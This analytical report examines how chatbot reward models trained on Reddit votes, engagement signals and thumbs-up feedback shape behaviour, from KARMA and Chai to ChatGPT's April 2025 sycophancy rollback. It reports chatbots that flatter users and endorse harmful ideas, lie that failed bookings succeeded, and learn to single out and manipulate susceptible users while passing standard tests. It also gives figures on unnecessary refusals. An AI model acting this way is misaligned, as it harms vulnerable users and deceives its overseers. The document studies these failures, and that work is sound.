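The chatbots DialoGPT and GPT-3 had learned the same pattern, and both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. The researchers measured how often the two models replied offensively to threads that ended with an offensive comment. They also tested Facebook's Blenderbot and a version of DialoGPT given further training on replies that were safe and took no side on the same threads.

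| Source of replies | Offensive, according to a classifier | Offensive, according to human raters | Agreed with the offensive comment, according to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 29.6% | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-3 | 41.0% | not rated | not rated |
| Blenderbot | 19.6% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, further trained | 18.2% | 18.4% | 17.2% |
| Reddit users | 29.8% | not rated | not rated |

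The classifier judged replies to 500 threads, and the human raters judged a sample of 250. The Reddit users' replies came from a separate set of 500 threads, because the test threads had no later human reply for comparison.

These rates apply only to hostile conversations. Across the full 2,000 threads, crowdworkers marked 179 of DialoGPT's replies (9%) and 389 of GPT-3's (19%) as offensive. The classifier was also unreliable on machine-written text, especially DialoGPT's, so the 41% for GPT-3 is a rough estimate. The crowdworkers' counts still support the finding that GPT-3 was more offensive than DialoGPT.

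A ranker matters most in these conversations because its scores almost entirely determine whether the user receives an offensive reply. If 30% of DialoGPT's candidates are offensive and each is independent of the others, a set of ten will include at least one offensive candidate 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰) and will almost always include an inoffensive one.

DialoGPT apparently learned to be offensive without swearing because threads with offensive phrases had been removed from its training data. Only 3.35% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of Reddit users'. If a ranker's training pairs were filtered the same way, they would probably still include many replies that were contemptuous but politely worded. Blenderbot, which was trained partly on polite conversations between crowdworkers, was the least offensive chatbot that the human raters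 judged, but also the most likely to agree with an offensive comment.

### KARMA's reward model

DialogRPT chose among replies that a chatbot had already written. *KARMA*, a May 2026 preprint by Scott and Roberts, used an evaluator trained on Reddit votes as a reward. They wanted chatbots to recognize when a conversation calls for humour, sympathy or restraint, and they expected Reddit karma to reflect this skill.

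They began with a public archive of Reddit posts. After removing explicit content, non-English comments and non-text content, they had about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. They don't define "explicit", but the filter evidently left some hostility, since they describe the remaining conversations as potentially toxic.

Each comment was then labeled as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. This adjusts for community size, so a popular reply in a small subreddit counts as much as one in a huge subreddit. It also means that a cruel reply popular in a small, hostile community gets the same label as a kind reply that is widely popular.

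The rule is lenient in threads with few votes. Reddit gives every new comment one point, and 40% of a two-point parent's score is 0.8, so a reply to that parent would count as rewarding even if nobody had voted on it. A reply to a heavily downvoted comment would pass even if its own score were negative, unless the researchers handled such cases separately, which they do not mention.

The reward model was a version of Meta's Llama with 1 billion parameters. It read the post, the parent comment, some competing replies and the reply in question, and estimated the probability p that the reply was rewarding. With y = 1 for a rewarding comment and y = 0 for any other, its training loss was

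loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

This loss evaluates each reply separately, unlike the pairwise loss used for preference data. The model was right on 70.8% of comments it had not seen. The researchers had removed subreddit names, usernames and posting times, hoping that the model would learn what makes a reply suitable in general instead of what each community likes.

They then trained six chatbots with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the chatbot. The reward was p, with a KL penalty weighted at 0.5. In its usual form, this penalty subtracts half the natural logarithm of how many times more probable a reply has become than it was under the original model. Because p cannot exceed 1, a reply that has become more than about seven times as probable gets a negative reward, even with the highest score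 from the reward model. This training pushed much less hard for high scores than the search that led ATT to profanity, which had no penalty.

Each chatbot was trained twice from the same starting point. One run used clean prompts from UltraChat, a curated collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and the other used Reddit conversations. Both runs used the same reward model.

### Toxicity, bias and flattery

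The researchers measured toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, which scores the toxicity of a model's continuations of given text. A negative change in the score is an improvement.

| Chatbot | Score before training | Change with clean prompts | Change with Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | −0.017 | +0.012 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | −0.030 | +0.010 |
| Llama 8B | 0.069 | +0.001 | +0.024 |
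| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | −0.034 | −0.067 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | −0.018 | −0.034 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | −0.039 | −0.021 |

Toxicity fell in five of the six chatbots trained on clean prompts and barely changed in the sixth. With Reddit prompts, it rose in three and fell in three. Scott and Roberts conclude that direct exposure to Reddit data can make a chatbot more toxic, and that using Reddit data only to train the reward model avoids this.

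However, the models split by family. Reddit prompts made both Falcon models and Llama more toxic and all three Pythia models less toxic. The two smaller Pythia models were less toxic after training on Reddit prompts than on clean ones. Average toxicity across the six models fell from 0.073 to 0.050 with clean prompts and to 0.061 with Reddit prompts. The starting model seems to matter as much as the prompts, but six small models from three families are too few to show why.

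The researchers measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its anti-stereotyped counterpart. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user believes, with a test from Anthropic. They treated lower scores as better on both.

| Chatbot | Bias: before | Bias: clean | Bias: Reddit | Sycophancy: before | Sycophancy: clean | Sycophancy: Reddit |
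|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.203 | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.182 |
| Falcon 7B | −0.123 | −0.268 | −0.221 | 0.470 | 0.355 | 0.210 |
| Llama 8B | 0.023 | −0.026 | −0.101 | 0.998 | 1.011 | 1.103 |
| Pythia 70M | −0.192 | −2.070 | −0.321 | 0.001 | −0.011 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.200 | −0.431 | −0.321 | −0.002 | −0.012 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.205 | −0.003 | −0.010 | 0.002 |

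The bias scores fell in all six chatbots with clean prompts and in five with Reddit prompts, but this may not be an improvement. If a score of zero means that a model has no preference between the two sentences, five of the chatbots already leaned towards the anti-stereotyped one, and training pushed them further from neutral. Despite the lower overall scores, clean prompts did not reduce racial bias. The researchers suspect that the reward model itself introduced this bias, in which case changing the prompts could not be relied on to fix the fault.

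Sycophancy fell in five chatbots with clean prompts, but the overall effect was not statistically significant. Reddit prompts produced the largest falls, cutting both Falcon models' sycophancy scores by more than half. People on Reddit argue a lot, so a reward model trained on their votes may have learned to score disagreement highly, though the researchers do not test this.

### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions. The scores here are negative, and higher scores (closer to zero) are better, so a positive change is an improvement.

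| Chatbot | Score before training | Change with clean prompts | Change with Reddit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −11.4 | −7.9 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −13.5 | −16.8 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −13.2 | −8.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −2.0 | +12.0 |
| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −14.2 | +17.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −8.1 | +5.9 |

According to the abstract, factuality fell consistently in every condition. The scores support this for clean prompts, where all six chatbots became less truthful. With Reddit prompts, the Falcon models and Llama became less truthful, but all three Pythia models improved, two of them greatly.

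Truthfulness fell even when the chatbots were given no Reddit conversations, so Scott and Roberts attribute the loss to the reward, arguing that votes favour what people like to hear over what is accurate. They ruled out damage to the chatbots' knowledge because training hardly changed their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. This is a reasonable check for the Falcon 7B and Llama models. But MMLU offers four answers to each question, and the Pythia models scored between 20% and 25% before training, no better than guessing, so their steady scores can't show whether training damaged their knowledge.

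### What changing the prompts can reveal

The clean data that gave the better toxicity results consisted of prompts for the chatbots. Both runs used the same reward model, so the experiment does not show how removing or relabelling offensive comments in the reward model's training data would affect the results. The researchers did filter explicit content out of that data, but they trained no reward model without the filter, so its effect is also unknown.

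Exposure to Reddit and exposure to the reward model are also less distinct than they sound. In PPO, a chatbot learns from the scores of its own replies rather than by copying replies from a dataset. If training on Reddit conversations made Falcon more toxic, the reward model probably gave higher scores to toxic replies in those conversations. Clean prompts may have hidden this bias, because a chatbot discussing recipes seldom writes an insult for the evaluator to score. A developer who concluded from the result that the reward model was safe to use might find it rewarding toxic replies again once real users became hostile.

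To test the effect of curation, researchers would need to train one reward model on all the comments and another on a curated set, then use each to train a copy of the same chatbot on the same prompts. A third run with a reward unrelated to karma would show how much of any change came from PPO itself.

In one smaller experiment, Scott and Roberts changed the reward model by adding the subreddit and time of posting to its inputs. Its predictions of karma improved by roughly 3 to 4%, but it was a worse reward for Falcon 1B. Falcon's toxicity rose to 0.100, compared with 0.041 under the original reward model and 0.058 before training. The researchers think the new model relied on which communities vote generously and learned less about what makes a good reply. They repeated the test only with Pythia 1B and reported a toxicity of −0.018, which may be an error because every other toxicity score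 in the paper is positive. This experiment also left the comments and labels unchanged, but the Falcon result is a warning against judging curated evaluator data only by how well the evaluator predicts votes.

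## Choosing the replies that keep users talking

Reddit votes record what readers thought of other people's conversations. A company with a chatbot in use can instead collect labels from its own users by logging what they do after each reply, such as answering at length, asking for a different reply, or leaving. These labels cost almost nothing to collect. But people also answer remarks that annoy them, so an evaluator trained on these labels could learn to favour provocative replies.

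In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues at Meta and New York University looked for this effect in the public's conversations with a later version of Blenderbot, the chatbot Deriu and colleagues had trained to swear. They used public logs from August 2022 to January 2023, which contain 3.1 million chatbot replies and as many user messages.

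### Labels from the user's next message

Nobody rated the replies in these logs. Pang and colleagues labelled each one good or bad according to what the user did next, and they tried several rules:

- Under "replied", a reply was good if the user sent another message.
- Under "length", it was good if the user's next message had at least k words, with k set to 5 or 20.
- Under the sentiment rules, the next message needed at least five words and a positive tone, according to a classifier trained on tweets. A looser version also accepted a neutral tone.
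- Under "joy and length", it needed at least five words and a joyful tone, according to an emotion classifier.

For each rule, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. They started from RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than the chatbot. The classifiers were right between 60% and 76% of the time on test sets where guessing would score 50%. The researchers dropped rules that depended on more of the conversation after the reply, such as counting all the user's later messages, because those labels were too hard to predict.

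The researchers then used each classifier to pick the best of 20 candidate replies from a 3-billion-parameter version of Blenderbot. The baseline was Blenderbot's ordinary reply.

### What each signal selected

Crowdworkers compared each selected reply with the baseline reply. The preference column below gives the percentage of comparisons the selected reply won minus the percentage it lost. The other columns show how many replies had each property.

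| Signal used to choose the reply | Preference over baseline | Sought information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Most probable candidate | +3.0 | 43.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Length, 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Length, 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0% | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| Positive or neutral, 5 words | +8.5 | 60.0% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
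| Positive, 5 words | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, 5 words | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The "replied" signal produced the most controversial replies and did not improve preference. The joy signal halved the share of controversial replies and improved preference. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial or hostile replies provoke the user into answering again. They did not test this with live users, so it is unknown whether the selected replies would have prolonged the conversations.

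The 20-word signal gave the largest gain in preference, but the replies it selected were unfriendly as often as those selected by "replied". Crowdworkers had a reason to rate unfriendly replies lower, because their instructions described a good reply as "sensible, engaging, and friendly". But only seven more replies in 200 were unfriendly than at baseline, too few to cancel an improvement in the others. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a long message from the user can also be a tirade against the chatbot. In that case, the 20-word rule labels the reply that caused the tirade as good.

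None of the classifiers strongly favored controversial replies. If 17% of the candidates were controversial, independently of one another, a classifier that always ranked controversial replies first would have selected one about 98% of the time. The "replied" classifier did so 24.5% of the time. It gave baseline replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1 and the selected replies 0.999, so selection depended on very small differences in score.

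The clearest change was that Blenderbot asked for information more often. Every signal raised the rate, in one case from 32.5% to 60%. Asking a question is an easy way to get a reply, and Pang and colleagues think some of these questions were slightly irrelevant attempts to keep the user engaged. But choosing the most probable candidate also raised the rate, to 43%, so not all of the increase came from the users' behaviour.

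### How firm the differences are

Each percentage for a reply's properties comes from 200 replies. The baseline's 17% is 34 controversial replies, and the 24.5% under "replied" is 49. For two shares p₁ and p₂, each measured on n replies, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

With n = 200, the main comparisons come out as follows.

| Comparison | Replies out of 200 | Difference in points | 95% interval |
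|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial: replied and baseline | 49 and 34 | +7.5 | −0.4 to +15.4 |
| Controversial: joy and baseline | 17 and 34 | −8.5 | −15.0 to −2.0 |
| Controversial: replied and joy | 49 and 17 | +16.0 | +8.9 to +23.1 |
| Unfriendly: replied and baseline | 25 and 18 | +3.5 | −2.6 to +9.6 |
| Unfriendly: joy and baseline | 12 and 18 | −3.0 | −8.2 to +2.2 |
| Unfriendly: replied and joy | 25 and 12 | +6.5 | +0.9 to +12.1 |

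The evidence that the joy signal reduced controversy is fairly good, and the gap between "replied" and joy is too large to be explained by chance. The increase in controversy under "replied" falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The increases in unfriendliness over the baseline could easily be due to chance, including the one under the 20-word signal, which has the same counts as "replied". The study would have needed about 1,200 replies per signal to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 9% to 12.5%.

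These intervals treat the samples as independent. If the versions answered the same conversations, a test that compared their replies to each conversation could detect smaller differences. But Pang and colleagues compared seven versions with the baseline on six properties, and about two of those 42 comparisons would fall outside a 95% interval even if selection had no effect.

The preference gains should also be read with caution, because the researchers began with 100 comparisons for each version and collected another 100 only if the first batch looked promising or the signal involved sentiment or joy. A version that did well by chance in the first batch kept those results in its final average, so the 12-point gain may be somewhat too high.

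### The judge behind the percentages

Crowdworkers chose between replies, but Pang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to identify which ones were controversial or unfriendly. On 50 randomly chosen replies for each property, its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

That result is less reassuring than it sounds because most replies were neither controversial nor unfriendly. If 9% of replies are unfriendly, a judge that always answers "no" is right 91% of the time. A random sample of 50 would contain only four or five unfriendly replies, too few to show how many GPT-3.5 missed.

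The same model did much worse at deciding which of two replies was better. It agreed with the researchers in 64.5% of 200 comparisons and chose the opposite winner in 14%. The majority vote of five crowdworkers agreed with the researchers in 86% and chose the opposite winner in 6.5%, so the researchers used crowdworkers to judge preference. They did not run a comparable check of crowdworkers on controversy or unfriendliness.

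A reply can also be controversial without being offensive. The judge checked whether a reply contained "anything controversial", so it might have flagged a chatbot for sharing a user's anger at an injustice. Pang and colleagues warn that reducing controversial replies could prevent discussion of serious matters, such as social justice or the misfortunes of everyday life, though they did not measure this. The joy signal seems especially likely to discourage such discussion, because a grieving user is unlikely to answer any reply joyfully, and the reply most likely to get a joyful answer may be one that changes the subject.

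Labels based on users' pleasure have other weaknesses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in logs from general-purpose chatbots, prompts followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, because users tend to leave those reactions at the end of a conversation.

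Pang and colleagues suggest adding safeguards to an engagement signal. When they excluded selected replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the preference gain rose from 12 to 15.9 points for the 20-word signal and from 9.5 to 16.8 points for joy. These increases probably overstate a filter's benefit, because the researchers excluded bad replies from the new versions but apparently not from the baseline, and a real filter would have to replace each rejected reply with another candidate.

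### Chai's reward model for engagement

Pang and colleagues examined replies without observing how users responded to them. Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the company trained a reward model on its users' behaviour and measured how many of them came back, but did not examine the replies themselves.

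Chai tried three kinds of label. Under the first, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages, which matches Pang and colleagues' "replied" label when K is 1. Under the second, a reply counted as engaging unless the user pressed a button to regenerate it. The third used ratings of one to four stars, which the app requested for 5% of replies. The reward model, a small version of GPT-2, estimated the probability that a reply was engaging. Chai used it to select the highest-scoring of four candidate replies, a method called best-of-n selection.

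Irvine and colleagues assigned at least 10,000 new users to each version and counted how many used the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Choosing replies that a reward model predicted would keep the conversation going raised this number by 12.1% compared with using no reward model. Choosing replies that the user was predicted not to regenerate raised it by 24.7%, and requiring both raised it by 30.3%. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. These are relative gains, so if 10% of users would have returned anyway, a 30.3% increase means about 13% would return.

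Of the three labels, predicting continuation lengthened the average conversation most, by 23.6%, but improved retention least. Predicting no regeneration lengthened the average conversation by only 3.6% but produced twice the gain in retention. A developer who cares only about retention therefore has a commercial reason not to rely on conversation length. Some users might also press the regenerate button because a reply was offensive, although they could equally press it because a reply was too tame.

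Irvine and colleagues report conversation length, regeneration, ratings and retention, but no measure of safety, so their results can't show whether the reward model made harmful replies more or less common. The preprint is also unfinished, with "X%" in place of some results. Chai Research still put the method into use. *Strategic Round II*, a company timeline, dates the deployment of a best-of-four reward model to March 2023 and credits it with a "huge boost" in retention.

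Chai's dataset may have given the app's heaviest users far more influence than others, because each chatbot turn supplied one training example. On one day in October 2022, half the app's conversations had ten messages or fewer, while 1.2% had more than 500. A 500-message conversation supplies about 50 times as many examples as a ten-message one, and the continuation label marks nearly all of them as engaging. Unless Chai corrected for this, its reward model learned disproportionately from the replies that kept the heaviest users talking.

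In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Chai's best-of-four selection is milder than training directly on feedback, and its users are real, so it may not have the same effect. If it did, a check of average replies could easily miss the manipulation.

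### Filtering what users wanted

Chai did measure safety a month later, in an experiment on the chatbot's training data. The app lets users edit a chatbot's replies, and the edits show what users would have preferred to read. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, trained one chatbot on all the edits and another only on edits that OpenAI's moderation tool had not flagged for hate, sexual content or violence. They trained a third on all the edits but added a moderation layer that rejected unsafe messages during conversations.

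| Chatbot | Safety score | 30-day retention compared with first row |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on novels and other literature | 50.5% | – |
| Further trained on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on all user edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Then trained on filtered user edits | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| All user edits, with moderation layer | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The safety score comes from a public toxicity classifier, separate from the moderation tool that filtered the edits. The classifier estimates the probability that each of 10,000 replies is toxic, and the score is one minus the average of those probabilities. A score of 45.7% therefore does not mean that more than half the replies were harmful.

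Training on unfiltered edits made the chatbot less safe than it was at the start, evidently because users wrote toxic language into some of the replies they wanted. Filtering the edits made the chatbot much safer but reduced the gain in retention by seven points. The moderated chatbot kept more users than the chatbots trained on filtered or unfiltered edits. Lu and colleagues conclude that a certain level of safety can increase retention, and they propose an optimal range for the safety score.

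Five chatbots are too few to find an optimum, and the results have no error margins. If the margins resembled the 4.5 points in Chai's earlier experiment, chance could explain the seven-point gaps. The filtered set was also smaller, so the two chatbots differed in the amount of training data as well as its content. The safety improvement is large enough to take seriously, but the experiment filtered text that the chatbot learned to imitate. Chai did not compare a reward model trained on all its users' signals with one trained on a filtered set.

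### Engagement signals in companion chatbots

This kind of evaluator could do the most damage in companion apps, because users confide in the chatbots. In 2023, after a Chai user's suicide, one of the company's founders told the news site Motherboard that Chai itself had optimized its chatbot to be "more emotional, fun and engaging" (the AI Incident Database holds a copy of the report). His remark describes the company's aim, but it does not show that an engagement reward model selected the replies this user received.

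Direct evidence of that kind is scarce, partly because companies seldom publish what they reward. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) notes this secrecy and uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain a chatbot's replies. The inferred reward summarizes how the chatbot behaves with vulnerable users, but it can't be used to identify the evaluator that shaped the behaviour, because different training methods can produce the same replies.

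*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chatbot that Meta developed for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. The team also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes.

Nie and colleagues decided against using those predictions as a direct reward because the models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns and too little to the latest reply. The models could also rely on the type of conversation as a shortcut, since romantic role-play and image requests drew positive signals at different rates. The team used the models that predicted continuation and thumbs-up reactions only to help rank candidate replies for the chatbot's training data.

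Their main reward model could also be over-optimised. It scored the twelfth version of the chatbot's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, but in a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team responded by treating any win rate above 65% as a warning.

Meta removed unsafe conversations from the user data before training its engagement models, and used safety classifiers to block unsafe messages in live conversations. The team reports no comparison with models trained on unfiltered data. Nie and colleagues' main response metrics cover refusals, preachiness, emojis and formatting, but not harmful or unfriendly replies. Unnecessary refusals on real users' prompts fell from over 20% to under 5%. Without a count of the harmful requests that the chatbot answered, readers can't tell whether it became better at recognizing them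 or just refused less often.

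## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and the use of thumbs-up votes as reward

ChatGPT users can give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These votes are more deliberate than the engagement signals that Chai and Meta collected, because users are judging the reply itself. In April 2025, OpenAI added the votes as a reward in training GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated chatbot flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas so readily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

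### How the votes entered the reward

OpenAI explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and gave more technical detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Engineers update ChatGPT by training a model to imitate a broad set of good replies, then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects what the model learns. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model.

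The April update changed the use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of users, and the freshness of its data. It added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

OpenAI's posts do not give the weights, but invented numbers can show how changes that look fine separately may fail together. Suppose that

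total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user votes

where w is the share of the weight given to votes. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on votes, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on votes (w) | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

If two changes each moved a quarter of the reward's weight to thumbs-up votes, the frank reply would still score higher after either change alone. With both changes, the flattering reply would score higher, and training would then make flattery more likely.

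### Why testing did not stop the launch

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, although OpenAI also tested questions about suicide and health. Tests built around attackers could easily miss sycophancy toward a lonely user who wants agreement.

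OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But training had already rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up votes, so it would probably do well on that measure even if it had learned only to flatter people.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes this test in more detail, using The New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate models down to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return daily.

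Experts at OpenAI also talk to each new model before launch, which the company calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some of them said the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

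OpenAI launched the model, which had good test results, despite its testers' subjective objections, and later called this "the wrong call". If the employees' account is right, the testers had identified the fault before launch, so the lack of a sycophancy test was only part of the problem.

### The harmful replies and the rollback

The update reached all users by Friday, 25 April, and complaints followed immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT called users geniuses and told one who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements. Replies like these can put a user at risk without containing a rude word, and that same user may give them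 a thumbs-up.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, released in late March and called GG internally, was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Since GG came before the April update, the reward added in April cannot be the only source of ChatGPT's sycophancy.

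The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The reporters describe harm throughout the spring and summer, but the April update was in use for less than a week, so these cases do not measure its effect or the effect of thumbs votes.

### What is known only from OpenAI

The complaints and the rollback were public, but the explanation for the fault comes from OpenAI itself, which called it an "early assessment". OpenAI's posts contain no test scores, no size for the A/B test, and no comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. That comparison would show most directly what the votes did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams blamed the fault on giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but this too is the company's own diagnosis.

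OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned to offer users an optional early testing phase and to give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs votes as a reward, but it said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help, but a developer would have to measure more than whether people come back, because HH did well on daily return.

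OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5 reduced sycophantic replies by more than two-thirds, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. The company also worked with over 80 licensed experts on a test of how its chatbots respond to people in distress. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, newer models followed OpenAI's safety rules 99% of the time, compared with 86% for earlier ones. These are OpenAI's own figures, though the non-profit laboratory Transluce also found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. None of these results shows whether thumbs votes still contribute to the reward.

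Many users liked GPT-4o, and some complained that GPT-5 was colder. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved* (Schechner, 2026) describes a man who cried when he learned that OpenAI planned to scrap the older model.

### Training on votes from simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams and Carroll had published a controlled study of this kind of training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot already trained to be safe, and placed it in four settings:

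- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful habit or impulse and wanted encouragement.
- In requests for advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and users could not see the error.
- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their own views.

A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The reward for each reply was the average rating, weighted by the probability P(k) that the simulated user would give rating k:

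reward = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), an algorithm that makes replies labelled good more likely and replies labelled bad less likely. KTO suits thumbs votes because it does not need pairs of replies to the same prompt. The new chatbot then held more conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle.

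Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged violence, theft and drug use in the therapy setting, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted reassurance about taking medicine from work to sell. The chatbot praised the plan and told her how to avoid being noticed. The researchers saw similar increases in harmful behaviour with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2.

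### How the chatbot picked out susceptible users

In those first experiments, every simulated user's feedback rewarded harm. Williams and Carroll then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice. The rest, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. In this experiment, the chatbot learned to single out susceptible users even when they were only 2% of the total.

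A short calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Let p be the share of susceptible users, g the reward that a harmful reply gains with them, and l the reward it loses with everyone else. If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, harmful replies increase the average reward only when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

At p = 0.02, g would have to be more than 49 times l. But if the chatbot can recognize susceptible users, it can give harmful replies only to them and gain reward however small the group is, although it still needs enough training examples to learn the pattern.

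The chatbot could identify susceptible users without a profile that called them gullible. In one test, susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to use favourite colour as the cue. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so it had to infer the difference from the conversation. It made more mistakes in that test, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Half the users in these tests were susceptible, which made the pattern easier to learn than when only 2% were.

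Standard tests mostly missed the change. Training often left sycophancy and toxicity scores unchanged, and when 2% of users in the therapy setting were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. OpenAI's evaluations also looked good before the April 2025 update launched, though its posts do not show whether GPT-4o treated different users differently.

The study does not estimate how often this would happen with real people. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic. They also chose the 2% figure rather than measuring it. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That share is much smaller than 2% but equals about 560,000 people.

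### Filtering the training data with an LLM judge

A developer might hope to keep the votes and discard the harmful conversations that earned them. Williams and Carroll tried this with GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge that could veto conversations before training. They tested four versions:

- A general instruction asked the judge whether the chatbot had behaved harmfully.
- A longer instruction gave it a set of principles to apply.
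- A 5-point scale measured harm, and the researchers discarded anything above 2.
- The general instruction again identified harmful conversations, but the researchers used them as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case. When the researchers combined the 5-point scale with the thumbs-down examples, the benefits were not additive.

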